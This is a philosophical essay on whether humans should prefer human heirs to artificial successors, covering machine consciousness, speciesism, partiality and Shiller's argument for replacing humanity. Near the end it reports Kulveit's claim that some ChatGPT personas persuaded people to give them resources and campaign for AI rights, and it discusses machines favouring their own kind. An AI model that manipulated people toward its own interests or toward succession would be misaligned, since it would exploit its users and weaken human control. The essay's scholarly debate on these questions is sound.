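1. At least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation have evolved or will evolve in the observable universe. With about a trillion galaxies, this requires only one such species per billion galaxies.
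2. These species are made of substantially different materials. In sulphuric acid, for instance, life might use silicon for jobs that oxygen and phosphorus do in our bodies, though carbon would probably still form the backbone of its molecules.
3. Some of the species that differ from us in this way are conscious. Otherwise we would be strangely lucky to have the one chemistry that produces consciousness.
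4. So consciousness can arise in substantially different materials.

In the third step, Pober and Schwitzgebel apply what they call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. They assume, until they learn otherwise, that our minds have no special place in the universe, just as astronomers assume about Earth. For illustration, they suppose that 20% of the thousand species, or 200, are conscious, and they find it unlikely that all 200 share our chemistry.

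Only a conscious being can wonder why it is conscious, so we would find ourselves among the conscious species however few there were. This weakens the argument from luck, but it is no reason to think that our chemistry is special. Without such a reason, it would be odd to be confident that no alien is conscious.

The argument does not extend easily to computers, and Pober and Schwitzgebel, who make it together, disagree about them. Pober thinks we should assume that present-day chips can't support consciousness until someone gives us reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that other materials can support consciousness, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon chips if they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

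They do agree that behaviour is worse evidence of consciousness in a machine. A companion paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argues that the Copernican assumption does not apply to things that people design to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. If an alien cries out when burned, nobody taught it to sound like us, whereas a chatbot that says it is in pain has learned from the writing of people who were. *Against Organic/Artificial Parity in Consciousness Attributions* (2024) therefore treats an organic alien as more likely to be conscious than an artificial being, other things being equal, while denying any deep difference between organic and artificial life. On this view, being organic is a clue to consciousness that better evidence could make unnecessary.

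The two sides still disagree about the machines in the fourth row of the table. Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that no machine that stayed a machine could have a mind like ours, so for them the row describes something impossible. Pober and Schwitzgebel leave the question open. But neither side has any reason to prefer the first ship to the second. Both views also allow that aliens, who share no ancestors with us, might be conscious.

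### Whether descendants keep our values

Descent might also matter because children tend to share their parents' values. If our descendants will still love their friends and hate cruelty, while machines may care about nothing we would recognise, we have a strong reason to want the future to belong to our descendants.

The economist Robin Hanson has challenged this reasoning for years, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs his argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. On this account, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong. He argues that AIs will resemble us more than people expect, since companies will design them to fill human roles and the law will constrain them, and that future humans will resemble us less. Human values have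 changed greatly over the centuries, mostly through competition and accident rather than through reasoning, and Hanson expects this drift to continue with or without AI.

Carlsmith finds the first half of this under-argued, since an AI could fit into the economy without sharing our values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the hard power. He takes the second half more seriously. But if Hanson is right that our descendants will drift until they create a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, that would be a reason to try to steer the future, and hardly a reason to stop worrying about who inherits it.

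Hanson often reminds people that they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and that beings who loved suffering would be glad of theirs too. A better question is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us if they thought it through. Perhaps Aristotle would come to see that slavery is wrong, in which case he had reason to welcome the change. If he would be horrified however long he reflected, his example gives us no comfort about our own descendants.

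So it matters how far values can drift and in what direction. Our descendants will start with bodies that feel pain, long childhoods and a tendency to love particular people, and these will constrain any culture they invent for a long time. Nothing comparable limits a machine's values unless its makers build in such limits. This gives humans a substantial advantage as heirs over the next few thousand years. The advantage shrinks over evolutionary time and is gone for the descendants in the bottom row of the table.

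Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, is happy to give AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that AIs will probably think in ways that resemble ours. The comparison is good if that prediction is correct, but a parent who accepts a child's conversion to Buddhism wouldn't accept the child poisoning people.

In any case, the advantage comes from having a human nature, which the children on the second ship would have in full. Hanson's scores for several futures in Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016) illustrate this, on a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best. He gives 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of "ems", which are working copies of human brains in computers. If biological humans go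 extinct a year after that, the score falls only to 4.9. Ems would begin with human minds, though without an unbroken biological line. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* allows that a digital human might solve many of our problems with AI, but objects that current systems are a very long way from being one.

Hanson also claims that we already have non-biological descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a descendant as a later thing that inherits features from an earlier one and tends to pass them on. Novels count, and pebbles that you kick into other pebbles barely count. AIs count much more, because they are absorbing nearly everything in our culture that they can. He writes that encoding ourselves in DNA was "a temporary choice". His definition is close to Roden's wide descent and has the same limitation. One of Hanson's readers replied that stretching the word to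 cover AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them as they care about their grandchildren. That is correct, but calling something a descendant in the ordinary biological sense doesn't explain why we should care about it either.

### Whether it is better to be undesigned

Elliot's defence of wild landscapes suggests another reason to prefer our descendants to machines. Natural processes produced human beings, and perhaps things that nobody designed have a value that manufactured things lack.

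The second ship does not quite test this, because its machine copies genomes that evolution produced. In a stricter test, engineers would choose every gene and happen to choose the same ones the other children have. It is hard to believe that these children would matter less. A broken arm would hurt them as much, and a doctor would have the same reason to set it.

A more promising idea is that a designed thing has no interests of its own. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026), a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Grace Helton allows that a chatbot can do well or badly in a sense, as a swimming pool or a car can, but argues that nobody can care for it for its own sake. Its interests, on her view, derive from what people want from it or from the function that makes it the kind of artifact it is. Bekkers and Ciaunica similarly argue that an organism's drive to survive is part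 of how its body works, while an AI has goals that its training imposed.

Both points may be true of today's chatbots, but they don't seem to be true because chatbots were designed. People bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog still has an interest in avoiding pain that has nothing to do with sheep. A couple might have a child purely so that someone will inherit the farm, and the child's life will still matter for the child's sake. Helton's argument relies on chatbots having no consciousness or deep values, so it doesn't apply to a designed being that had them. Natural selection also "imposed" our drives on us, as much as training imposes an AI's, and did so whether or not they made us happy.

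Design does raise a separate problem about the makers' conduct, since shaping a successor's values may seem like brainwashing it. Carlsmith thinks this is often a confusion. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and you divert it to one that will create Bill, you have not brainwashed Sally, because she never exists. But he adds that modern AI training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, and that the worry is more serious there. If the worry is justified, it gives us a reason to treat artificial minds better, but it doesn't make them less valuable than minds that arose by accident.

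### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In the best-known argument that machines could be conscious, a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Tom Cuda proposed it in 1985, and David Chalmers developed it in the 1990s. Each chip sends the same signals to its neighbours at the same moments as the neuron it replaced, so the patient behaves the same way throughout and never reports a change. If we trust the reports, the patient is still conscious after the last neuron is replaced, and so a silicon brain can be conscious.

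Pober and Schwitzgebel think the argument fails, although they accept a version of its conclusion. Following Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block, they doubt that any chip could do exactly what a neuron does. A neuron's behaviour depends on the lengths of its fibres, tens of thousands of channels in its membrane, chemicals in the blood, and nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes. Probably only another neuron could reproduce all of that. They also think it reasonable to distrust what the patient says halfway through.

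Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that the patient's thoughts would come to seem mechanical or foreign, as they do in depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves, and that experience would fade until none was left. As partial evidence, they cite studies of artificial limbs. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". This evidence is weak because an artificial leg does little of what a living leg does, whereas the chips are supposed to do everything the neurons did.

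They also say that a patient who behaved and reported feeling exactly the same after a full replacement would count against their view. But they predict that behaviour, which includes speech, would survive the operation. A patient with perfect chips would say "I feel fine" whether or not they felt anything, so this test could not distinguish the two cases.

If the argument does work, it would remove one objection to machine heirs by showing that silicon can support a mind. It would not show that descent is unimportant, because the operation changes what the patient is made of but not the fact that the patient has human parents. The example of the second ship changes ancestry and keeps the material the same.

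Gradual replacement also takes place within one life, and the patient's memories and character continue throughout. Neither a baby nor a machine built from scratch has such continuity with anyone, so the case shows at most how someone alive today might survive into a world of machines.

The change could instead happen gradually, with each generation having slightly more artificial parts than its parents, until nothing biological remains after a few hundred generations. There may be no clear point at which the generations stop being human, but the last could still differ from the first, just as a mountain differs from a plain even when no sharp edge separates them.

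Near the end of that process, a couple with fully artificial bodies might build a child by combining their two designs. The child could have its mother's temper and its father's laugh, share their culture and learn from the family's history, though no cell had passed from them to it. On Kolodny's account, the couple would lack one reason to favour this child over a stranger's, but they would still have every reason that adoptive parents have.

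## Whether preferring one's own species is justified

People who want the future to belong to humans can think that humans may favour humans without thinking that humans are better than anyone else. Their attitude may be like that of a lifeguard who sees two children drowning, can reach only one, and swims to her own daughter. She need not think that her daughter matters more than the other child, and she would expect the other child's father to save his own child if he were on duty.

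A stronger claim is that humans have higher moral standing than other beings. If so, everyone, including visitors from other planets, has a reason to put humans first, which philosophers call an agent-neutral reason. The lifeguard's reason to save her daughter first is agent-relative, because only people with a special tie to her daughter have it. Neither claim requires the species itself to have interests, since the beneficiaries are individual people.

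McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, uses Martians to separate the two claims. His example is a man with a severe brain condition whose mental abilities match those of a dog. If being human gives the man higher standing, Martians who understood morality would owe him more than they owed the dog. If he only has a special tie to other humans, the Martians would have no reason to favor him over the dog. They might still have to treat him well out of respect for the people who care about him, as we do with other people's pets.

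### Whether humans have higher standing

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) contains the best-known argument against higher standing. In outline, it runs:

1. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. Race and sex give us no reason to discount someone's interests, because they have no bearing on how much a thing hurts.
3. Species has no bearing on this either.
4. So discounting a being's interests merely because of its species is a prejudice.

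In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer says speciesism is parallel to racism and sexism "in important respects", which leaves room for differences. His argument also allows us to treat beings differently when their interests differ. Pigs, for example, have no interest in voting, and Singer thinks killing is more serious when the victim is aware of having a future. But on his view, if a man and a dog suffer equally, their suffering counts equally.

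Many people want to say that the man has higher standing because he belongs to a species whose normal members can reason. McMahan replies with a theological example. Suppose all humans are born sinful and deserve hell, except one woman whom God accidentally made without sin. A just God would judge her by whether she is sinful, not by what is typical of humans. Likewise, the man does not gain the standing of a reasoning being just because most humans can reason. A defender of the species view could say that punishment is a special case because it should depend on the individual, but would then have to explain why standing should not.

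Shelly Kagan doubts that Singer has proved that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Anyone who thinks human pain counts for more will reject Singer's first premise, so Singer needs an argument for it. Kagan also doubts that most of us are speciesists. He suggests that we care about persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Hardly anyone thinks Superman's pain matters less because he comes from another planet.

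The impaired man is not a person in this sense. Kagan answers that the man *could have been* one if his brain had developed normally, whereas the dog could not. He calls such beings "modal persons" and suggests that they have higher standing than animals with the same abilities, though he isn't confident that the view can be defended.

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, raises several problems for it:

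- Kagan's official definition covers only those who have lost the chance to become persons, so it leaves out healthy newborns. But it is hard to see why a lost chance should count for more than a live one.
- If we widen the definition to include potential persons, a mature foetus seems to count for more than the impaired man, since it is closer to being a person.
- A future gene therapy might gradually turn a dog into a person. Dogs would then be potential persons too, and the view would no longer favour humans.
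- On McMahan's account of identity, each of us is a conscious mind. If the man's brain never had the capacity to support a person, no person could have been *him*, so very few impaired humans would be modal persons.

Only the last of the four objections depends on a disputed theory of identity. Kagan could keep the narrow definition and rank newborns separately, but then his view would look designed to produce the answers people already want. It also gives us no reason to put humans above self-conscious, rational artificial successors, because they would already be persons.

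### What people say when abilities are equal

Psychologists have tested whether people favour humans because of their abilities or because they are human. In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues ran six studies with over 2,000 participants. Most participants put humans before animals even when the researchers described the animals' mental capacities as equal or more advanced. The result was the same whether the researchers described the capacities of particular individuals or those typical of the species.

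Kagan's account can't easily explain the second result, because if the animals' whole species is as mentally capable as ours, its members are persons or could have been. But participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, so part of the usual preference for humans comes from beliefs about humans' mental capacities. Some participants may also have kept thinking of an ordinary pig, since a pig with a human mind is hard to imagine.

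Children seem to prefer their own species less strongly than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave 622 adults and children aged five to nine a choice between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one human. The researchers conclude that people probably learn to rank humans so far above animals. The result should make us cautious about calling the adult preference innate, although children might just be worse at judging what is at stake.

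None of this shows whether the preference is right. Most people once thought it obvious that their own nation or race came first.

### Williams on the human prejudice

Bernard Williams defends the weaker claim, that humans may favour humans, in *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks critics of speciesism mistake this preference for the belief that humans are important to the universe. Williams argues that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is either important or unimportant to it. Humans are more important *to us*. If we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent they are.

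One of two differences Williams points out between racism and preferring one's own species is how people defend them. Racists who had to justify their treatment of black people usually claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and self-serving. By contrast, people treat "it's a human being" as a reason on its own. Adding more reasons might not help them. To justify insecticide by pointing to human culture, we would have to say that it is simply better for us to flourish than for insects to, and Williams thinks the variety of insects is one of the wonders of evolution.

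Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, since a racist could also say "he's white" and give no further reason. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams is describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer the moral question. A racist who gave no further reasons would still be a racist, so the lack of further reasons can't make favouring humans acceptable.

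The second and more important difference is that no animal can take part in an argument about how humans and animals should live together, so humans have to decide. A white man who asks only how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because the people he is talking about can speak for themselves. The difference would disappear for machines that could understand and argue about their own treatment. Williams says that creatures who could answer back would raise an altogether new sort of question.

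He also asks why self-awareness or rationality should matter if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value it. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument relies on the cosmic test again. This is a good challenge to Kagan but a weaker one to Singer, who starts from suffering. A burn is bad for the pig that feels it, even if it has no cosmic importance. According to The New York Review of Books, Singer uses the phrase "the point of view of the universe" only as a metaphor for our ability to care impartially about every sentient being.

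Some utilitarians describe this impartial concern by imagining an observer who knows everything and cares equally about everyone. Williams thinks that taking in all the world's suffering at once would be unbearable, and that anyone who truly acted on it would want to destroy the planet. Grau quotes Singer's reply that the observer would take in the world's pleasures too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose destruction. Grau answers that so much suffering would torment any sane agent, whatever pleasures came with it. But this shows only that nobody could bear to feel everyone's pain. People can weigh suffering impartially without feeling it, as a doctor in a crowded emergency ward does when treating the worst injuries first.

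### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends by imagining several kinds of alien visitors. If they come to kill us, he thinks the moral question is fairly easy, and we defend ourselves. Others might be kind but so disgusting that we can't bear to live near them. A third group is wise, fair and pleasant enough to look at, with long experience of running peaceful societies. They propose to remove our prejudices painlessly, along with as much of our culture as necessary. Finally, they might conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never be better until they remove us.

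Williams argues that if wise aliens reached this conclusion, people who reject any preference for their own species might have to agree with them, without claiming that the aliens would reach it. If these people felt reluctant, they could not be sure that their reluctance was more than self-serving prejudice. Other people would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", and Williams closes by asking, "Which side are you on?" He thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to our species, an ethical idea we already have but have never needed to spell out, because no other species on Earth can appeal to the same idea.

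Singer has replied that people often ask this question in wartime to make doubt look like treason, and that we should be on the side of whoever is doing right. He accepts that this might mean siding with aliens over humans. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, the economist Tyler Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would sign up to fight on the aliens' side, and Singer answered that Cowen had just met one. Singer was assuming that the aliens were wiser than us and gave full weight to human interests.

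Singer's answer is consistent, but we can reject it without appealing to species loyalty. Most of us think it is wrong to kill innocent people even to make the world somewhat better. Savulescu, who opposes the human prejudice, also thinks we could resist, because people have reasons of self-interest and autonomy that don't depend on what is best overall.

We can test whether species loyalty adds anything by considering someone who is in no danger. Suppose a human astronaut and a friendly alien of a third species are watching from a distant planet. Neither has friends on Earth, and both can see that killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong. If Williams is right, the astronaut has an extra reason to help. Many of us would feel that she does, but that reason seems small beside the one she shares with the alien.

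### Whether a species is like a family

The astronaut's extra reason might resemble the lifeguard's. McMahan accepts that a parent has a special reason to help a child, but doubts that species membership works in the same way. He imagines a range of relations, with parenthood at one end and membership of the animal kingdom, which gives nobody a special claim, much further along. Liberals now regard loyalty to one's race as harmful. McMahan puts species membership close to race because it is a purely biological relation, and two humans need not know each other or share any values. He allows in *The Ethics of Killing* that species membership might have "minimal moral significance" (quoted in Grau 2015, *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*).

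The parallel with family is weak in another way. If a shared life justifies favouring one's children, as adoption suggests, it gives little support to favouring humans in general. A woman who has lived with a dog for ten years shares more of her life with the dog than with a stranger on another continent. The bioethicist Baruch Brody defended animal research by comparing our preference for humans to our preference for our own family, nation and generation. In *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research*, Sebo (2015) answers that none of the usual justifications for those preferences supports favouring humans in research, and that in some respects they support favouring animals.

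Species loyalty could be useful even if belonging to the same species has no importance in itself. National loyalty can lead people to make sacrifices for one another, and loyalty to humanity might similarly lead them to look after severely impaired people. McMahan thinks the overall effect is bad, because far more animals suffer from our indifference than impaired humans gain from our concern. Grau replies that a sensible speciesist would not condone most of the harm we do to animals. That may be true, but McMahan is describing the effects of the loyalty people actually have.

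Grau's main answer is that in ordinary speech "human" means more than a biological category. Someone who argues against nationalism by saying "but we are all human beings" is appealing to a common life, with its language, friendships and griefs, rather than to shared genes. McMahan objects that some severely impaired people can't share in most of that life. Grau thinks they still belong to a kind that typically does, and that this can matter. For example, most of us think a person born with the mental abilities of a dog has suffered a misfortune, whereas an ordinary dog has not. This is a good reason to think species affects how we judge a life, but pitying someone more does not mean they have higher moral standing.

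The ordinary meaning of "human" may also include more than its defenders want. Savulescu imagines that half the people around us turn out to have silicon-based bodies. He expects we would not much mind, and concludes that species does not matter. Grau answers that we would still think of both halves as human, so the example only shows that the *biological* category does not matter. If he is right, machines that grew up among us and shared our lives might come to count as human too. Only the biological meaning reliably excludes them, and McMahan compares that meaning to race.

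### Preferring our own kind to AI successors

In 2025 the AI researcher Nina Panickssery used partiality to argue against AI successionism, the view that we should be happy for better artificial beings to take humanity's place. Successionists often ask her why only biological humans should have value. She says she does not hold that view and agrees that it would be hard to justify. She prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she does not want anyone to do this to humanity.

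Panickssery would accept gradual change like that from our ape ancestors to humans, if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She would also consider letting computers simulate her family's future evolution at high speed, provided the simulated people really lived their lives. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

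Panickssery's position avoids the weak claim that only humans can have value. But her examples include wrongs that have little to do with partiality. It is wrong to sterilise even a stranger against their will, and it would be just as bad if a cleverer troop of chimpanzees did it as if llamas did. A case in which the chimpanzees freely stop having young and leave the planet to the llamas would test the preference itself. Some people would still find this sad, but it is much harder to say who has done wrong.

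Readers of her essay objected, among other things, that biology also gives us an urge to hurt people who oppose us, which we try to control, so we still have to decide whether to endorse a preference that comes from biology. One answer is that preferring one's own kind need not harm anyone. This is reasonable for now, but it may not stay true if there are machines that want a share of the future. The study of children's choices also casts some doubt on whether a strong preference for humans is innate, though the children chose between humans and animals, not between human and artificial heirs.

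A second objection was that "my kind" is too vague. If Panickssery would accept simulated descendants, she doesn't require living bodies. If she would accept a grandchild adopted from a distant people, she doesn't require close genetic ties. One reader concluded that her disagreement with successionists is only about how much change to accept. But a vague preference can still be real, as a preference for one's friends is. The objection does show that her preference depends on several things, including resemblance, affection and consent, and that some machines could have all of them.

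Another reader said that we might come to love artificial successors as we love grandchildren, and would want to meet them before deciding. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks partiality must always favour humans, but it gives us no reason to accept successors we have never met.

Panickssery's defenders pointed out that most people probably want humanity to continue, and that AIs which don't exist yet have no wishes for us to frustrate. This seems to be the best support for her view, because it relies on what living people want and on the fact that nobody is worse off if we decline to create a successor. An argument from kinship would at most give people a reason to favour relatives who already exist.

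### The comparison with racial preference

Most of us would condemn a man who said he didn't think white people were superior but would like everyone in the future to be white because he preferred his own kind. His position sounds uncomfortably like Panickssery's view. Critics such as Matthew Barnett therefore accuse people who favour humans over AIs of a similar bias.

A natural reply is that humans differ from machines much more than races differ from each other. Machines might have no childhood, hunger or fear of death, and we may reasonably prefer heirs who would understand our poems about these things. This is a preference for certain experiences rather than for a species, so it would give us no reason to reject machines that had those experiences, and it might lead us to reject some of our own distant descendants.

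A better reply is that the man's wish targets people who exist. He is telling his black neighbours that the world would be better without people like them, and any policy that carried out his wish would harm them. If no conscious machines exist, a preference for human heirs cannot insult or harm them. The two cases would be much more alike if we created conscious machines and then gave their pain less weight because they were machines. So partiality is a better reason for not creating artificial successors than for mistreating them once they exist.

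### Whether machines may prefer machines

The lifeguard accepts that other parents may save their own children first. If species partiality is like this, conscious machines may also favour machines. *Slandering Speciesism* describes our bond with other humans in this way. The bond comes from the fact that their nature is *ours*, not from any superior human quality, so members of another species could say the same about one another. The paper adds that if some members of a species could make agreements with us and claims on us, we would have to recognise all of its members as our moral equals. If this applies to machines, their equality would limit how far either side could favour its own.

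Many people seem to accept the symmetry, at least between species. In *Humans First*, many participants thought every species should give priority to its own members. Some also thought humans were more valuable in an absolute sense, which is the claim about moral standing.

By symmetry, machines that favoured machines would be no more biased than humans who favour humans, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that partiality will protect humanity. Machines would still not be permitted to kill us to take our resources, any more than the lifeguard may drown another child to save her own, but that protection would come from the prohibition on killing, not from species loyalty. If machines become more powerful than we are, we might regret having taught them that each kind should look after its own.

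People can try to avoid the symmetry by saying that only humans have a kind worth being loyal to, perhaps because machines have no common history. But machines could develop one, and it would be strange if our right to favour humans depended on machines never doing so.

### How great a loss partiality can justify

Ordinary partiality has limits. A lifeguard may save her daughter instead of one other child, and perhaps instead of two, but it is doubtful that she may let fifty drown. According to The New York Review of Books, Singer defends close personal ties because they are among the greatest sources of happiness, but he denies that they entitle parents to buy luxuries for their children before meeting other people's basic needs.

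We can treat partiality towards humans as a multiplier on human interests, and a small multiplier won't always put humans first. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that there are about 10^19 insects. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, insects would together matter as much as 10^13 humans, or about 1,250 times the eight billion people alive. With a multiplier of ten, insects would still outweigh us by 125 to 1.

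Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also describe a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. On the same assumptions, the ants count for as much as ten people, so you could justify saving your neighbour only by giving them more than ten times the usual weight. Most people would save the neighbour without hesitating. This is more likely because we doubt that ants feel much, or deny that many tiny interests can add up to one life, than because our partiality is very strong. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not say whether such calculations should change our priorities or make us reject the principles behind the calculations.

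Moderate partiality toward our own species would be enough to justify choosing human heirs over equally good artificial ones, because nobody has to suffer for the choice. It might also justify choosing human heirs whose lives would be somewhat worse. But it could not justify making a billion conscious machines miserable so that a few people could live more comfortably, just as loving your daughter does not entitle you to enslave the neighbours' children for her benefit.

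## The argument for replacing humanity with artificial successors

Suppose an island has enough land and sunlight to support either a thousand people with ordinary human lives or ten thousand conscious machines with much better ones. No current islander would have to leave or die early, and they are only deciding who comes after them. A moderate preference for their own kind might justify choosing human children over equally happy machines, but these machines would be far happier, and there would be ten times as many of them.

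In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if humanity had to choose between continuing and being replaced by machines with better lives, the decent choice would be replacement. He thought humanity could face such a choice by the end of this century.

### Shiller's argument

In simpler words, he argues as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and creativity.
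2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. So artificial beings could have much better lives than ours, and could live them on fewer resources.
4. Resources are finite, and those that support humans would do more good by supporting artificial beings.
5. When we can make future lives much better and it costs us relatively little, we ought to do it, even if this changes who will live those lives.
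6. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be comparatively low.
7. So once such beings are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

The extinction Shiller proposes would involve no force or suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He does not claim that anyone is obliged to take part. He thinks replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but that a right to reproductive freedom may still entitle people to have children in the ordinary way.

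Shiller calls the premise about future generations the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts his defense of it with a rule most people accept, that we should not make small gains for ourselves by causing far greater losses for future generations. The rule seems to hold even when our choice changes who will be born, as with the wasteful policy Lawrence Johnson discussed, so our duties to the future can't all be duties to avoid harming particular people.

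If that is right, Shiller argues, we must also have a reason to make the future better. When our choice determines which people will exist, we can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one, so a reason to avoid the worse-off group is also a reason to choose the better-off one. He adds that nearly every large policy does both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could justify almost none of them.

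This last point shows that future benefits can make up for future harms, but Shiller also needs to show that they can require a sacrifice from us when no harm is at stake. The joys of a child's life can make up for its illnesses and disappointments, for instance, yet few people think those joys oblige anyone to have the child. The point about choosing between groups is stronger, since the islanders are going to create somebody either way. One could answer that making the future worse than it would otherwise have been is different from failing to improve it. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on our choice, it is unclear how it would "otherwise" have been. But it seems fairly clear on the island, where people have had human children for centuries and will go on doing so unless they decide to stop.

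### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

Shiller expects some readers to say that human lives are good partly because they are hard. He agrees that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, but replies that we could give artificial beings whatever difficulties are good for them, including death, gambling problems and a tendency to fail at love. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and parents don't teach their children to waste money so that being solvent will mean more to them later. This seems right, but designing the difficulties creates a new problem. Nobody can reasonably resent evolution, but a machine could reasonably resent a person if it learned that they had chosen its gambling problem for its own good.

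Perhaps we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller doubts that this would work as well, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and most traits depend on complex interactions between genes and environment. His doubt is less convincing if AI becomes as capable as he assumes, since people who could design an ideal artificial life could presumably also make a lot of progress towards curing ageing.

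He also argues from efficiency, because even a perfected human needs farmland and living space. But that matters only if a larger number of good lives is better than a smaller number. If what matters is how well off people are, the islanders could dwindle to two hundred perfected humans with plenty of room. Shiller deliberately leaves open *why* we have duties to the future, but his reply about resources works only on some answers. (The philosopher Frank Hong resists the arithmetic in another way, by counting welfare group by group.)

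Humans also add to the world's variety, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could vary much more than humans do, and that humans have destroyed much natural variety. Machines might need only part of the Earth and could leave the rest wild. He also thinks it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. But in a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth and give the animals' resources to artificial beings, which would leave little of the wild Earth he offers to people who value nature.

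He then concedes that preserving a species may have value in itself. If it does, he says, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough, and most resources could still go to the machines. So his argument does not require human extinction. Fifty people in a village on the island's headland could keep the human form and lineage going for some time, much as a laboratory colony would for the screwworm.

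A village of fifty people might not satisfy someone with Cohen's conservative bias, who wants to keep a particular valuable thing even when a better one is available. They may think the valuable thing is human civilisation, which fifty people can't keep going. Shiller says he can think of only one irreplaceable feature, our naturalness, and that it would be ad hoc to prize this above everything else. But a conservative doesn't need to find a feature that machines lack, just as a college can keep its old hall without claiming that no new hall could match it.

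### People who want children

Shiller's argument requires that people now alive lose little, but they stand to lose more than comfort in old age. Many people want children more than almost anything else. He compares his principle to Julian Savulescu's view that parents should select the child with the best prospects among those they could have, and he thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon. But a couple choosing between two embryos will have a human child either way, whereas the islanders would give up having one. Even Rulli, who assumes a duty to adopt, lets people set it aside for something central to their lives.

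Since Shiller rules out force, anyone who wants human children may have them, which makes extinction very unlikely. Suppose that 900 of an island's 1,000 people choose artificial children, while the other 100 have three human children per couple. If every child grows up and does the same, each generation is 50% larger than the last. The sixth has more than 1,100 members, so the island regains its original population within two centuries. To prevent this, somebody would have to persuade every new generation to stop having human children, or use the force that Shiller forbids. Without force, he can reasonably hope only that most people choose artificial children.

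Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who opposes succession, objects in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. He also warns against mistaking success in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He says some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If the islanders agreed to make way for machines after years of talking with them, it would be hard to know how much weight to give their consent.

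### Doubts about the machines

Shiller assumes that machines could be conscious. He grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created a conscious machine, but he thinks that people who rely on this doubt have not addressed the moral question and might have to change their minds as the science improves.

He is right about that, and the doubt may not be enough even now. If each human life on the island is worth 50 points and each machine life 90, then the human future is worth 50,000 points at any one time, and the machine future 900,000 if the machines are conscious. Someone who just multiplies values by probabilities will choose the machines if the chance that they are conscious is above about 6%.

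Whether the machines would live well matters more than how likely they are to be conscious. If conscious machines are as likely to have wretched lives, valued at minus 90, as good lives, valued at plus 90, their expected value is zero, however sure we are that they are conscious. Shiller assumes that it will be fairly easy to give them good characters and good lives. But companies build AI systems mainly to be useful, and a useful being can be miserable, as many farm animals have been.

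A mistake would also be very hard to undo. If the islanders keep having human children for another fifty years while they study the machines, they lose at most fifty years of better lives, but if they die out and the machines turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice. Kulveit similarly says that we might destroy things whose value we don't yet understand. Shiller could accept this, since he recommends replacement only once we can create better lives, and extra caution would just postpone it. His token population would also make a mistake easier to undo, provided the machines let it grow back.

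### Barnett on delaying AI

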